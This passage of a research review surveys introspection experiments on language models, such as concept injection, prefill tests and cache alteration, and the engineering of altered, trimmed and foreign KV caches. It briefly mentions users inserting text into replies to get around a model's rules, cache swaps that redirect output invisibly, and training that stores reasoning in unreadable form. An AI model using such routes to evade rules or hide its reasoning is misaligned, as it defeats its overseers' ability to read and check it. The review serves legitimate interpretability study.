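Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025) started this line of work. The method, concept injection, adds a vector representing a known concept to the residual stream. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before its reply to the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations over prompts about other words.

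In the main experiment, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts into the model's network, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, stayed coherent and claimed the detection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way up. The production models claimed no detections in 100 trials without an injection.

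The rule about order matters because a model under injection tends to start talking about the concept, and could then infer the injection from its own odd words. In one trial, the model denied any injected thought, described a mental state that felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer. In another, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

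Lindsey also checked whether the vectors just make the model more likely to say yes. When they were injected during unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as factual ones, the model didn't say yes more often. Random vectors worked much less well than concept vectors. They needed a considerably larger norm to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

The main experiment is incomplete evidence about the cache. The injection started just before the question and continued to the end of the reply, so it disturbed the positions that produced the answer. The model could have reported the disturbance without reading anything from earlier positions.

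In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept only over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, so the concept had to reach the model's answer through the cache. The model was then asked which word it was thinking about or, in a separate run, to repeat the sentence. All the models named a related word and copied the sentence correctly well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. But a model with "bread" in its cache could name that concept without recognising that it is in any particular state, just as someone who has to name a word will name whatever is on their mind.

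### The word the model didn't choose

In Lindsey's prefill experiment, the model read a sentence and had to say which word came to mind. Before it could answer, the experimenter filled in its reply with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude models typically said it was an accident, which was correct.

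Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the "bread" vector added over the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted word. The text was identical. When the vector was added at layers slightly above the middle of the network, Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. It sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind, and in one case it withdrew its explanation as too strange.

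The measurement covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the vector for a different word didn't have the same effect as adding the matching one, so an arbitrary disturbance isn't enough. Adding the matching vector after the inserted word, over the tokens of the question, had no similar effect either. If activating the concept of bread simply made the model more likely to accept "bread" as its own word, the vector should have worked there too.

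Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether it meant a word. It could estimate from the sentence how likely it would have been to answer "bread", or it could check what it was about to say, as stored at the earlier positions. The two methods agree in an ordinary run. After the concept of bread is injected, the sentence still makes "bread" an unlikely answer, but the stored states contain the concept. Opus 4.1's answer shifted with the stored states, so Lindsey concludes that it consults its earlier intentions.

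That conclusion is a little too strong, because the model would also use the cache to work the word out again, and above the injected layer the sentence's entries have "bread" mixed into them. A model that rederived its answer from those entries would assign "bread" a fairly high probability, much as it would if the sentence had been about baking. So the experiment rules out a judgement that relies only on the layers that the injection left alone. It doesn't show whether the model retrieved a plan to say "bread" or formed one afresh from an altered reading of the sentence. Lindsey does allow for a range of strategies between these extremes.

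The model forms its prediction of the next word at the position just before the reply. In a finer intervention, an experimenter could restore the clean entries for the sentence, keep the altered ones at that single position, and see whether the model still accepts the word.

The injection makes a word fit even though the model would never have chosen that word without it. A model that can only judge whether the word fits therefore accepts it as its own.

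### Altering only the first turn

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues designed their experiment so that the intervention ended before the model answered. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and wrote both turns of the conversation beforehand. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 only while building the cache for the first user message and the first reply. The second user message asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The second reply began with "The answer is", and the researchers measured the probability that the next token was "yes".

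The result depended heavily on what else was in the prompt. One version included the document based on Janus's post about the cache, together with the abstract of Lindsey's paper:

| Prompt | "Yes" with a clean cache | "Yes" with an altered cache |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Question and explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% |

These are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector. The transcript is the same in both columns, so the difference of 39 percentage points can only come from the altered cache entries. The document barely changed the answer when the cache was unaltered, so it didn't simply make the model say yes.

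The accuracy of the explanation seems to matter less than one would expect. The researchers scored 24 combinations of question and document by averaging the rate of correct yeses and the rate of correct noes, so that guessing gives 50%. With the explanatory document, the original question scored about 70%. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed especially salient, scored between 68% and 84%, and it did best when the document was meaningless Latin filler. Telling the model, falsely, that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. So the model can detect that something is different without an accurate explanation of the cause. The vague question may also be easier because an injected concept really is salient, and a model can report that without considering its own past states.

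In a separate test, the model had to identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. It had to answer with a number from a shuffled list, so a mere tendency to say "death" or "truth" would not produce the right digit. The text contains none of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept. With the best of the 24 prompts, the researchers recovered 1.66 bits from the scores at layer 62, near the top of the network. The original question gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanatory one. Under the best prompt, the answers were right 99.9% of the time for programming and 89% for death, but never for cats or bread.

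The controls were unrelated questions asked after the same injections. Answers to questions with a clear answer, such as whether water contains oxygen, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, shifted by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Some of the effect could therefore come from injections shifting uncertain answers in general. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

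Two larger models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the explanatory document, but other documents worked about as well. Llama 3.3 70B scored 75.2% with no document and only 37.9% with the explanatory one, mostly because it then answered yes in 97% of the runs with a clean cache. Both also had information about the concept, but less of it, at 1.19 and 0.92 bits under their best prompts.

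In the smaller model, the probability of "yes", read with the logit lens, came close to 100% around layer 60 and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Earlier layers may therefore have detected the injection even when the final answer is "no".

### Noticing that something is wrong, and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither did so in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The models named the right concept much less often, in at most 13.9% of cases for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

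When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong answers would probably be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Instead, the wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but not what it is, and then make up an answer.

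When models name the injected concept correctly, their own steered words seem to lead them to the answer. In most of these experiments, the injection continues during the reply and pushes the model towards words about the concept. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept far less often, especially when the injection had been in later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. The wrong guess "apple" typically appeared after about 12 words, while the right answer took up to 43 on average, depending on the layer.

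The part of that result that didn't change is more informative about the cache. With the injection off, the positions where the model writes its reply start from clean vectors, so the detection must come from cache entries stored while the model was processing the prompt. A much larger model thus shows the same effect that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in theirs.

Lederman and Mahowald are cautious about the detection rates as well. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Even at one of the better layers, under a strong injection, it claimed in 29% of coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected its own injection more often than it gave either of these answers at that layer, so they think a real effect remains. That effect may be absent in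 small open models, where *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that a general shift towards "yes" accounts for the entire rise in affirmative answers. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for a model as large as Claude Opus 4.

The "apple" result seems to conflict with the 1.66 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply, correctly, that knowing only that something is odd isn't enough to pick the right concept out of nine. But Lederman and Mahowald also reasonably answer that the injected concept can persist in the cache and influence a choice from a list without the model recognising it as the injected one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and note that information about the concept was highest under prompts where detection was at chance, which fits two separate processes better than one.

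### Injected vectors against suggestive prompts

If models only detect that something is odd, odd text should trigger the same response. Singh and colleagues tested this without intervening on the activations. They used "gaslight prompts", which tell the model that it is obsessed with some concept and relates everything to it.

Singh and colleagues first gave the models two possible answers, an injected thought or no intervention. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But Llama also classified many of the gaslight prompts as injected thoughts. Then they added a third answer, manipulation of the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B hardly detected anything in either version. The researchers take this as evidence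 of general anomaly detection, with no special sensitivity to hidden states.

The toy model shows why the distinction might be hard. A reader that sees only A's second-layer value, 1.75, can't tell whether someone added 2 to a token with value 1 or the token's value was 7/3. It must compare 1.75 with the first layer's 0.5 to detect that the two are inconsistent. A suggestive prompt and an injected vector can likewise produce similar states in the upper layers, and only a comparison with the text shows which state the text implies.

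Pearson-Vogel and colleagues object that manipulated text also changes the hidden states, so a model that confuses the two cases may have access to the state and be wrong about where it came from. I think this is a sound objection to the conclusion that models lack access, but it doesn't fully explain their failure. The gaslight instruction is visible in the prompt, so a model could recognise that case by rereading the text, without introspection, and these models didn't manage even that. Their failure probably reflects how they handled an unfamiliar three-way question as much as what they could access.

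For Singh and colleagues, reacting to an odd state also falls short of the second-order process they require for introspection. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues reject this distinction. They count detecting the anomaly as introspective access if an internal change causes an accurate report through an internal route and the report isn't just the concept appearing as a word in the output. The disagreement is more about what "introspection" means than about the evidence, and examining the mechanism helps more than asking the model more questions.

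### How an altered state becomes a report

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injection. They broke the output of the feed-forward blocks into features, which are directions that tend to respond to recognisable kinds of input. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. Just above the injected layer, very many other features each respond to disturbances in particular directions. These "evidence carriers" suppress the gates, so the model can answer yes.

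When they reset the top-ranked gates to their values from a clean run, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates reset, the model still named the concept correctly 46.2% of the time when forced to name one, compared with 57.7% before. The gates therefore control whether the model claims to detect an injection, while most of the information about which concept was injected takes another path. This evidence from inside the network supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detection from identification.

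It also argues against the simplest deflationary explanation, that some concept vectors happen to point towards "yes". If that were the whole explanation, injecting A − B and injecting B − A couldn't both lead to detection, but both did for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts. The mechanism also doesn't respond to everything unusual, since random vectors had little effect in Lindsey's and Pearson-Vogel's experiments. It seems to detect many directions, some much better than others.

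Later training affects how readily a model reports an injection. The base version of Gemma, which had been trained only to predict text, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has published versions from each stage of training, the difference between injected and clean trials first appeared after the stage that trains the model to prefer better replies over worse ones. Training also teaches models to refuse requests and to deny having inner states, which lowers detection. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

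Attention contributed little in Macar's experiments, and removing whole attention layers had little effect. Zou and colleagues found the opposite in three smaller models. The difference may come from where the vector is injected. If the injection also covers the position where the model answers, as in Lindsey's main set-up, attention doesn't have to carry the evidence there from an earlier position. Zou and colleagues altered only one of ten labelled positions, and the model had to name that position or answer "none" at the end of the prompt. Averaged over six sets of labels, the models named the right position in 44% to 66% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

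The researchers found a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers that affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. These later heads attended mostly to the token right after the altered one. An injection thus spreads, because the next position reads the altered entry and stores a trace of it in its own entries at higher layers. When the researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those from a clean run, the model reported positions less often, although the altered states were still in the cache. This is a partial version of the rebuild test, restricted to the components that read the cache.

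Such traces arise easily. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify which, using the model's vector at the end of the prompt. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of base training, the model reached 89.6%. Even in networks with random weights and no question in the prompt, a classifier found the right sentence in 31.5% of cases directly after the list and in 21.5% after 256 more tokens, compared with 11.1% by chance. Attention carries traces forward even in an untrained network, so training adds the ability to turn a trace into an answer. Rubin and colleagues infer that a model can learn to locate a disturbance without gaining broad access to its own computation.

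### From artificial states to ordinary ones

Attention processes keys and values altered by an injected vector just as it processes any others. So if altering the cache changes a model's report about itself while the text stays fixed, states at earlier positions can affect such reports. Janus's argument established only that the architecture permits this influence, while the experiments show that it sometimes occurs in trained models.

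How much it carries in an ordinary conversation is much less certain, partly because of the size of the changes involved. In their main setting, Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as a typical vector at that layer. The difference between a state in which "hob" had a probability of 0.25 and one in which it had 0.15 is presumably tiny by comparison. A model might detect a change as large as the added vector but miss one that small.

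The question "Do you detect an injected thought?" is also unsuited to ordinary states, because the correct answer in every ordinary run is no. A mechanism that responds when states don't fit the text should not respond when they do, so its successes aren't evidence that the model can describe a state that fits the text.

The prefill experiment is more relevant to ordinary states, because a model could usefully check words against its earlier expectations all the time. Lindsey points out that models never encounter concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for another purpose. The ability to detect inserted words may have developed because users sometimes insert text into a model's replies to get around its rules, and a model that compares those replies with its earlier predictions is harder to fool. If so, the ability also operates on ordinary states during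 normal use. Lindsey's evidence for this is indirect, though, and suggests several narrow mechanisms, since the layer that worked best for injected thoughts had no effect on the inserted words.

Telling a model what to think about can produce an ordinary state with known contents, without injection, but the model could then report those contents by relying on the instruction. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. The concept was clearly present in the middle layers, more so than when the models were told not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by the last layer, so it didn't disturb the copying.

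A more promising approach would start with a report that the model already makes and remove information from the cache. Suppose a model reliably reports that it nearly wrote "hob". An experimenter could remove the direction for "hob" from the cache entries at the last "the", leave the rest of the sentence alone, and repeat the question. If the model still answers "hob", it can infer the word from the other entries. If it now answers "cooker", the earlier report depended on what was stored at that position. The removed vector would be no larger than the one the model had put there, which also avoids the worry about size.

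## Trimmed, edited and foreign caches

Researchers who inject vectors break the link between text and cache on purpose, and ordinary software often breaks it too, to save memory or time. A program may delete old entries, splice in entries from another request, or load entries that no text produced. These caches differ in what someone would need to recompute them, and therefore in what information a model could use that is missing from its transcript.

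### What a deleted token leaves behind

Take the toy model with the text A = 1, B = 3, and suppose the program deletes both of A's cached values but keeps B's, which are 1.5 and 2. B's second-layer value is $\tfrac18A+\tfrac58B$, so it is 2 only because A was 1. If we then add C = 5, the deleted token still affects the result:

| | A was 1, then deleted | A was 5, then deleted | Rebuilt from B alone |
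|---|---|---|---|
| B's cached value, first layer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B's cached value, second layer | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| C's number after the second layer | 9.75 | 10 | 9.875 |

Anyone who sees B = 3 and the kept value $v$ can recover the deleted token, since $A=8v-15$. In a real model, an entry mixes information from thousands of tokens, so recovery is much harder.

A modified form of the proof still covers this trimmed cache. The weights, the full original text and the rule for deleting entries together determine every number in it. Someone with the complete log can reproduce those numbers by rerunning the text and making the same deletions at the same moments, but the remaining text alone isn't enough, because it gives 2.25 whatever A was. So a model with a trimmed cache can use information about a deleted passage that isn't in its remaining transcript, even though nobody has injected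 anything. If the program deletes A before processing B, however, B carries no trace of A.

*vToken* (2026) summarises several ways that programs choose what to delete. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, a sliding window keeps the most recent ones, StreamingLLM keeps the recent ones and the first few, and some programs delete at random. If deletion is random, even the complete log doesn't determine the cache without a record of the random choices.

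After a token is dropped from the cache, the entries of tokens that came after it may still contain part of what it contributed. Engineers usually treat deletion as final, and *BellowsKV* (2026) states that a dropped token "is gone for every later query", which is true of the token's own entries.

Deleting entries lowers accuracy. When Qasim and colleagues compared five deletion rules with a full cache, only 5% to 28% of the output tokens matched those produced with the full cache. In *AbridgeKV*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics while keeping a quarter of the entries for generated text. On a subset of 60 problems, the model scored 29.8% with a full cache. Keeping the first and most recent tokens lowered the score by 7.1 points, deleting entries at random lowered it by 11.7, and using attention to choose which to delete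 lowered it by 19.8. Between 38% and 58% of the answers reached the length limit. Cai and colleagues point out that the model had not been trained on a cache with missing entries. These figures measure the effect of losing direct access to the deleted tokens, not how much the remaining entries preserve.

When sliding windows are part of a model's design, as in Gemma, rerunning the whole text with the same windows still gives the same cache. Information can also travel beyond the window, since each layer can carry it up to one window further. The 24 sliding-window layers of Olmo 3 7B, each covering 4,096 tokens, could in principle carry a trace across about 98,000 tokens.

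### Summaries that carry more than their words

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how much such traces can matter. They trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then deletes the block's entries from the cache but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

The same eight-billion-parameter Qwen model then ran in two ways. In one, the program kept the summaries' cache entries. In the other, the model wrote summaries the same way, but the program then discarded the cache and rebuilt it from the prompt and the summaries alone. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy was 66.1% with the kept entries and 50.8% with the rebuilt ones.

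This is the previous section's rebuild test, with a deleted passage instead of an injected vector. The gap is probably too large to be chance, but it may overstate how much the traces help. The model had trained on entries computed with the block in view, so the rebuilt entries were unfamiliar to it as well as missing the traces. A model trained to restart from its summaries might show a smaller gap.

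A second experiment looked for a specific trace. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a reasoning text written in advance, so the words of the summaries didn't depend on it. They then trained a classifier to read the digits from the summaries' cache entries, where guessing gives 10%:

| Entries used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
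| Next summary, written after the block's deletion | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Summary before the block | chance | chance |

The next summary could never attend to the passcode, so the digits must have reached it through entries computed in between. In the smaller model, the classifier could hardly read the digits from that summary at the fourth layer (10.8%) but could at the last (26.5%). This fits the rule that a trace moves up at least one layer each time it passes between positions. A small four-layer transformer showed the same leakage, which stayed constant during training while the model's accuracy on the task improved, so the traces seem to come from the architecture. The classifier's success doesn't show that the model uses the digits or could report them.

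Cai and colleagues compress a model's reasoning without writing a readable summary. After each 512-token block of reasoning, the model processes a set of "pause tokens", extra inputs that produce no output but attend to the block. The program then deletes the block's entries and keeps some of the pause tokens' entries, a quarter as many on average. The same pause tokens follow every block, so only those entries hold information specific to a block. Rebuilding them from the pause tokens alone would recover nothing about the deleted reasoning, though a program with a saved copy of that reasoning could rerun it.

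This model scored 43.0% on 446 competition problems, compared with 43.8% for one trained on the same data with a full cache, and its answers were not longer. It does much better than models with simple deletion because, during training, errors in later blocks adjust how the pause tokens store earlier blocks. Training therefore directly rewards the model for storing information about its earlier work in an unreadable form and using it later.

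### Long conversations and removed reasoning

When a conversation outgrows the model's context limit, the software can cut the oldest messages and send the rest as a new text. The server then computes new cache entries, and the only traces of the missing part are in the words of later messages. Alternatively, a program can delete the oldest cache entries and keep the rest, which still carry traces of the missing part because they were computed when it was present. A user who sees only the remaining messages can't tell which of the two happened.

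Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* describes a third policy. Recent Claude models stop generating when they reach the limit and return a notice, leaving the next step to the developer. According to Cai and colleagues, coding agents typically write a text summary between 250,000 and a million tokens and continue from it. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) considers a newer design that keeps the summary's original cache entries, because recomputing them lowers accuracy.

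The same choice comes up with the private reasoning that many models write before a reply. In the secret-number game, suppose the reasoning includes "I'll go with 62" and the reply is "I've picked one." Before the next turn, the provider can do one of three things:

| What happens to the reasoning | Where 62 could be at the next turn |
|---|---|
| The provider keeps it in the prefix | In the text, which the model can read |
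| The provider removes it and reprocesses the shortened text | Nowhere, unless the reply gives it away |
| The provider deletes its entries but keeps the reply's | As a trace in the entries for "I've picked one" |

If the provider reprocesses the shortened text, the model can't retrieve the number by any kind of introspection. If the provider keeps the reply's cache entries, a correct answer would be evidence that the model had access to a trace, provided it didn't just favour 62.

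Anthropic documents the first two policies for different models. For Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6 and Haiku models up to 4.5, the service removes earlier reasoning once the user sends a new message, and processes the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there". For later models, it keeps all earlier reasoning by default. According to the documentation, dropping a block also changes the cached prefix from that point onwards, as we would expect if the server computes new entries for everything after the block.

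Even when the reasoning stays in the prefix, the user doesn't see it in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and many models return no reasoning text by default. So a model may correctly reveal a number that appears nowhere in the user's transcript just by reading it in the prefix.

Other providers leave the choice to developers. AWS offers a setting for its agents, off by default, that removes reasoning from turns they have already processed. Thinking Machines' *Sequence Extension* explains that if the history keeps a Qwen3 model's reasoning, each turn's text begins with all of the previous turn's text, so the program can reuse the cache. If the program strips the reasoning, the texts diverge at the first missing token.

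According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models also have a restriction on reusing reasoning: a block of it is valid only after exactly the messages, instructions and tool descriptions that preceded it, and only some other models can read it. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the service drops Fable's reasoning and Opus answers without it. If the conversation moves back, Fable can read its reasoning again.

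According to the same page, developers who delete a secret from a conversation should also delete every later block of reasoning. The prefix check would reject those blocks anyway, but the rule also makes sense because they may repeat the secret or depend on it, just as B's entry depends on A.

### Erasing a passage after the model has read it

Sometimes a program has to remove a wrong or malicious passage from a long text that the model has already processed. The exact method keeps the entries before the passage and recomputes everything after it, which is slow if the passage came early. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *KVEraser* that deleting only the passage's own entries can fail completely, because the passage has already influenced the later entries.

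Their alternative leaves those later entries unchanged. A trained "eraser" fills the passage's positions with artificial keys and values that counteract its influence. In the toy model, to erase A = 1, a program could put 2 in A's first-layer slot and 3.125 in its second-layer slot. If C = 5 comes next, the result is 9.875, the same as without A. But B's entry is still 2, and the correction doesn't work for every continuation. With C = 7, the result is about 12.6, while the text without A would give 13.

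The real eraser learns from many examples to produce corrections that work across later questions. In Li and colleagues' controlled tests with 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of text, it nearly matched the accuracy of full recomputation. It took 29.6% longer on the longest texts than on the shortest, while the time for full recomputation grew 17.6-fold. The resulting cache depends on the whole original text, the model's weights and the eraser's weights. With this cache, the model behaves as though it had never read the passage, but someone who examines the later entries may still find information about the passage.

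### Passages processed separately

A search assistant may give a model the same documents many times, in different orders and after different instructions. To save time, a program can compute each document's cache entries once and join them as needed. In the toy model, if the program processes B = 3 alone and then joins it to A = 1, B keeps its second-layer value of 2.25. No text produces this cache, because the first-layer values identify the tokens as 1 and 3, and processing that text gives B a second-layer value of 2.

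Li and colleagues call such entries under-conditioned because they lack information they should contain from earlier text. Entries kept after an earlier passage is deleted have the opposite fault, since they contain information from text that is no longer there. If the program computed a stitched passage's entries from that passage alone, they contain no information that isn't in the transcript, and the model has to connect the documents later, with fewer layers left to do it.

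Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *KV-Repurpose*, measured the cost on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They moved each document's keys to their new positions but corrected nothing else. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer overlap with the right one, from 0 to 1:

| Question set | Documents needed | No documents | Full recomputation | Reused entries |
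|---|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER | One | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA | Several | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| MuSiQue | Several | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Several | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Reuse didn't hurt performance when the answer was in one document, but hurt it considerably when the model had to combine several. Removing the irrelevant documents recovered only part of the loss. CacheBlend recovers some of the lost performance by recomputing the small share of tokens that the missing attention affects most. As Zhang notes, such methods allow reuse in any order but lose a little accuracy, so the result still isn't the exact cache.

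Stitched entries can also carry traces of text that isn't in the current prompt. If a program saved a document's entries while answering one user's request, those entries would contain traces of whatever came before the document, and the model would read those traces when the entries were reused for the next user. Ikeda and colleagues give an example of this leakage and avoid it by computing each document's entries in a separate request that contains no user's text.

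### Entries computed with other weights

A cache also depends on the weights, so the same text gives different entries in different models. DroidSpeak, a Microsoft Research system, shares caches between fine-tuned variants of one model by recomputing some layers and reusing the rest. Methods for cache-to-cache communication train a separate network to convert one model's entries into a form another model can use.

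Recomputing such a foreign cache requires the text that the sending model read, the sender's weights and those of any converter, so the receiver's own weights and transcript aren't enough. If both models read the same text, the receiver benefits from the sender's processing of it. The receiver may also get information about a text that never appeared in its conversation, if the sender read a private document. A program can also replace part of a conversation's cache with entries from another topic. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) reports that this can redirect what the model writes while the visible prompt stays the same.

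A model usually can't use a foreign cache without conversion. *LightThinker++* (2026) describes compressed cache entries as a memory that doesn't transfer between models. A cache from a closely related model is more troublesome, because its entries have the right shape and nothing visibly fails.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, showed that a server can accidentally receive cache entries that a different version of its model computed. Large services keep a store of caches that many servers share, and several common systems look up entries by little more than the tokens and the model's name. Song and colleagues demonstrated such mix-ups with 12 models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

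In the clearest experiment, two adapters (small sets of weight changes added to a shared base model) were trained to give film reviews opposite labels. One of them gave the label it was trained to give in 94% of cases when it used its own cache, but in only 64% when it used entries computed by the other. The prompt text was the same in both cases, and no error message appeared. In another test, replacing only the first quarter of the prompt's entries (33 tokens) lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%, and replacing more made little further difference.

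The effects of other mismatches varied widely. Entries from an older version of the weights lowered accuracy on the reviews by 14.3 points in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 1.4 points in one with 32 billion, which could be chance. When the server read the stored numbers in the wrong format, accuracy fell to about 47% on the reviews and to zero on reasoning problems. A chat model that received entries from its base version for 18 of 20 prompts scored 94% with or without them, so good answers don't prove that a model is reading its own cache.

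Song and colleagues propose that the key under which a system stores entries should record everything that affects them. For a text $x$ and settings $c_1$ and $c_2$, they require

$$KV(x,c_1)\neq KV(x,c_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Key}(x,c_1)\neq\text{Key}(x,c_2)$$

The settings include the adapter, the version and precision of the weights, and the number format of the cache. A second rule gives different keys to customers who aren't allowed to share. An adapter's name isn't enough to identify it. In one system, someone replaced an adapter's weights but kept its name, and a server then loaded the old adapter's entries for all 5,376 tokens of a prompt. Song and colleagues therefore identify adapters in that system by a fingerprint of their contents.

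In Zhang's scheme for selling caches, each cache comes with the model's identity, the number format and the length of the text, and the buyer's software must reject any cache that doesn't match. The results of Song and colleagues suggest that the identity would have to specify the exact weights, since providers often update a model without renaming it.

Zakharova's argument about authorship also extends to states when the cache entries are foreign. A model reading entries that another model computed could correctly report that a word was surprising but be wrong about which model was surprised.

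### Caches that never came from a text

Developers can also skip the text and train keys and values directly. Prefix tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a set of artificial cache entries placed before the user's message. Eyuboglu and colleagues use a simplified version to compress long documents into what they call Cartridges. The model generates questions and answers about a document, and training adjusts the entries until the model responds as it would with the whole document in its context.

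On long-document benchmarks, Cartridges matched the accuracy of having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory. With a Cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few speakers, the model translated better than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context. Training a Cartridge on the raw document alone let the model recite it perfectly but made the model worse at answering other questions.

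A Cartridge depends on the document, the generated conversations, the training settings and the frozen weights. It can't be recomputed from the conversation, because its entries don't correspond to any tokens. It is also very unlikely to match the cache of any text. One position's entries in Gemma 3-4B take up more than a million bits, while the choice of a token takes 18, so ordinary texts can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible caches, and nothing in training keeps a Cartridge within that fraction.

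With a Cartridge, a model can answer questions about a book that its transcript never mentions. If someone asks whether it has read the book, it will presumably say yes, because the Cartridge was trained to make it respond like a model that has. But it has not processed the book in that conversation, so it has no earlier states of reading to recall.

A different design removes the tokens from a model's reasoning. At each step, the program feeds the final vector back as the next position's input instead of choosing a word. Kontonis and colleagues mention several methods that replace written reasoning with internal vectors in roughly this way. In the toy model with the text 1, 3, such a program would start the next position at 5.375, B's final number, and the first layer would cache half of that, 2.6875.

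When a model feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input, that output reaches the cache, and later layers can work on it without the loss that comes from reducing it to a word. If the program makes no random choices, the prompt, the weights and the number of such steps still determine every cache entry. Rerunning the procedure restores the entries, but running the visible text through the model in the ordinary way does not, because the text doesn't include the fed-back vectors. Such a model could choose a number that appears in no transcript. It would choose the same number each time it ran from the same prompt, whereas a model that samples its reasoning in words can choose different ones.

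### Would a model notice?

None of these studies, and apparently no other published work, asked a model whether the cache it was reading was its own. The closest evidence comes from *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which changed words in the answers of 19 models while the models were still writing them. Every model assigned lower probability to the text that followed a change, but almost none reported tampering. Some strayed from their original answer, and others repaired the sentence without comment. Models that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

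A foreign cache might be harder to notice, because the transcript is intact. A model could detect it in principle, since the first-layer entries identify the tokens and the upper-layer entries don't match what the model's own weights would produce from those tokens. But the model would have to redo much of the computation to find the mismatch, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for checking. In the experiment with opposite adapters, the model often gave the other adapter's label instead.

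## Rounding, batching and quantization

The proof that the text and the weights determine the cache assumes exact arithmetic, but graphics processors usually store a model's numbers in 16 bits and round constantly. Two runs over the same text can therefore produce slightly different cache entries, even if nobody has injected a vector, deleted a token or changed a weight. The differences are usually tiny, but occasionally they change a token, and the two runs produce different texts from then on.

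### Why the order of addition matters

Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, the numbers it can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. FP16 keeps 10 digits after the leading 1, and the 32-bit FP32 keeps 23.

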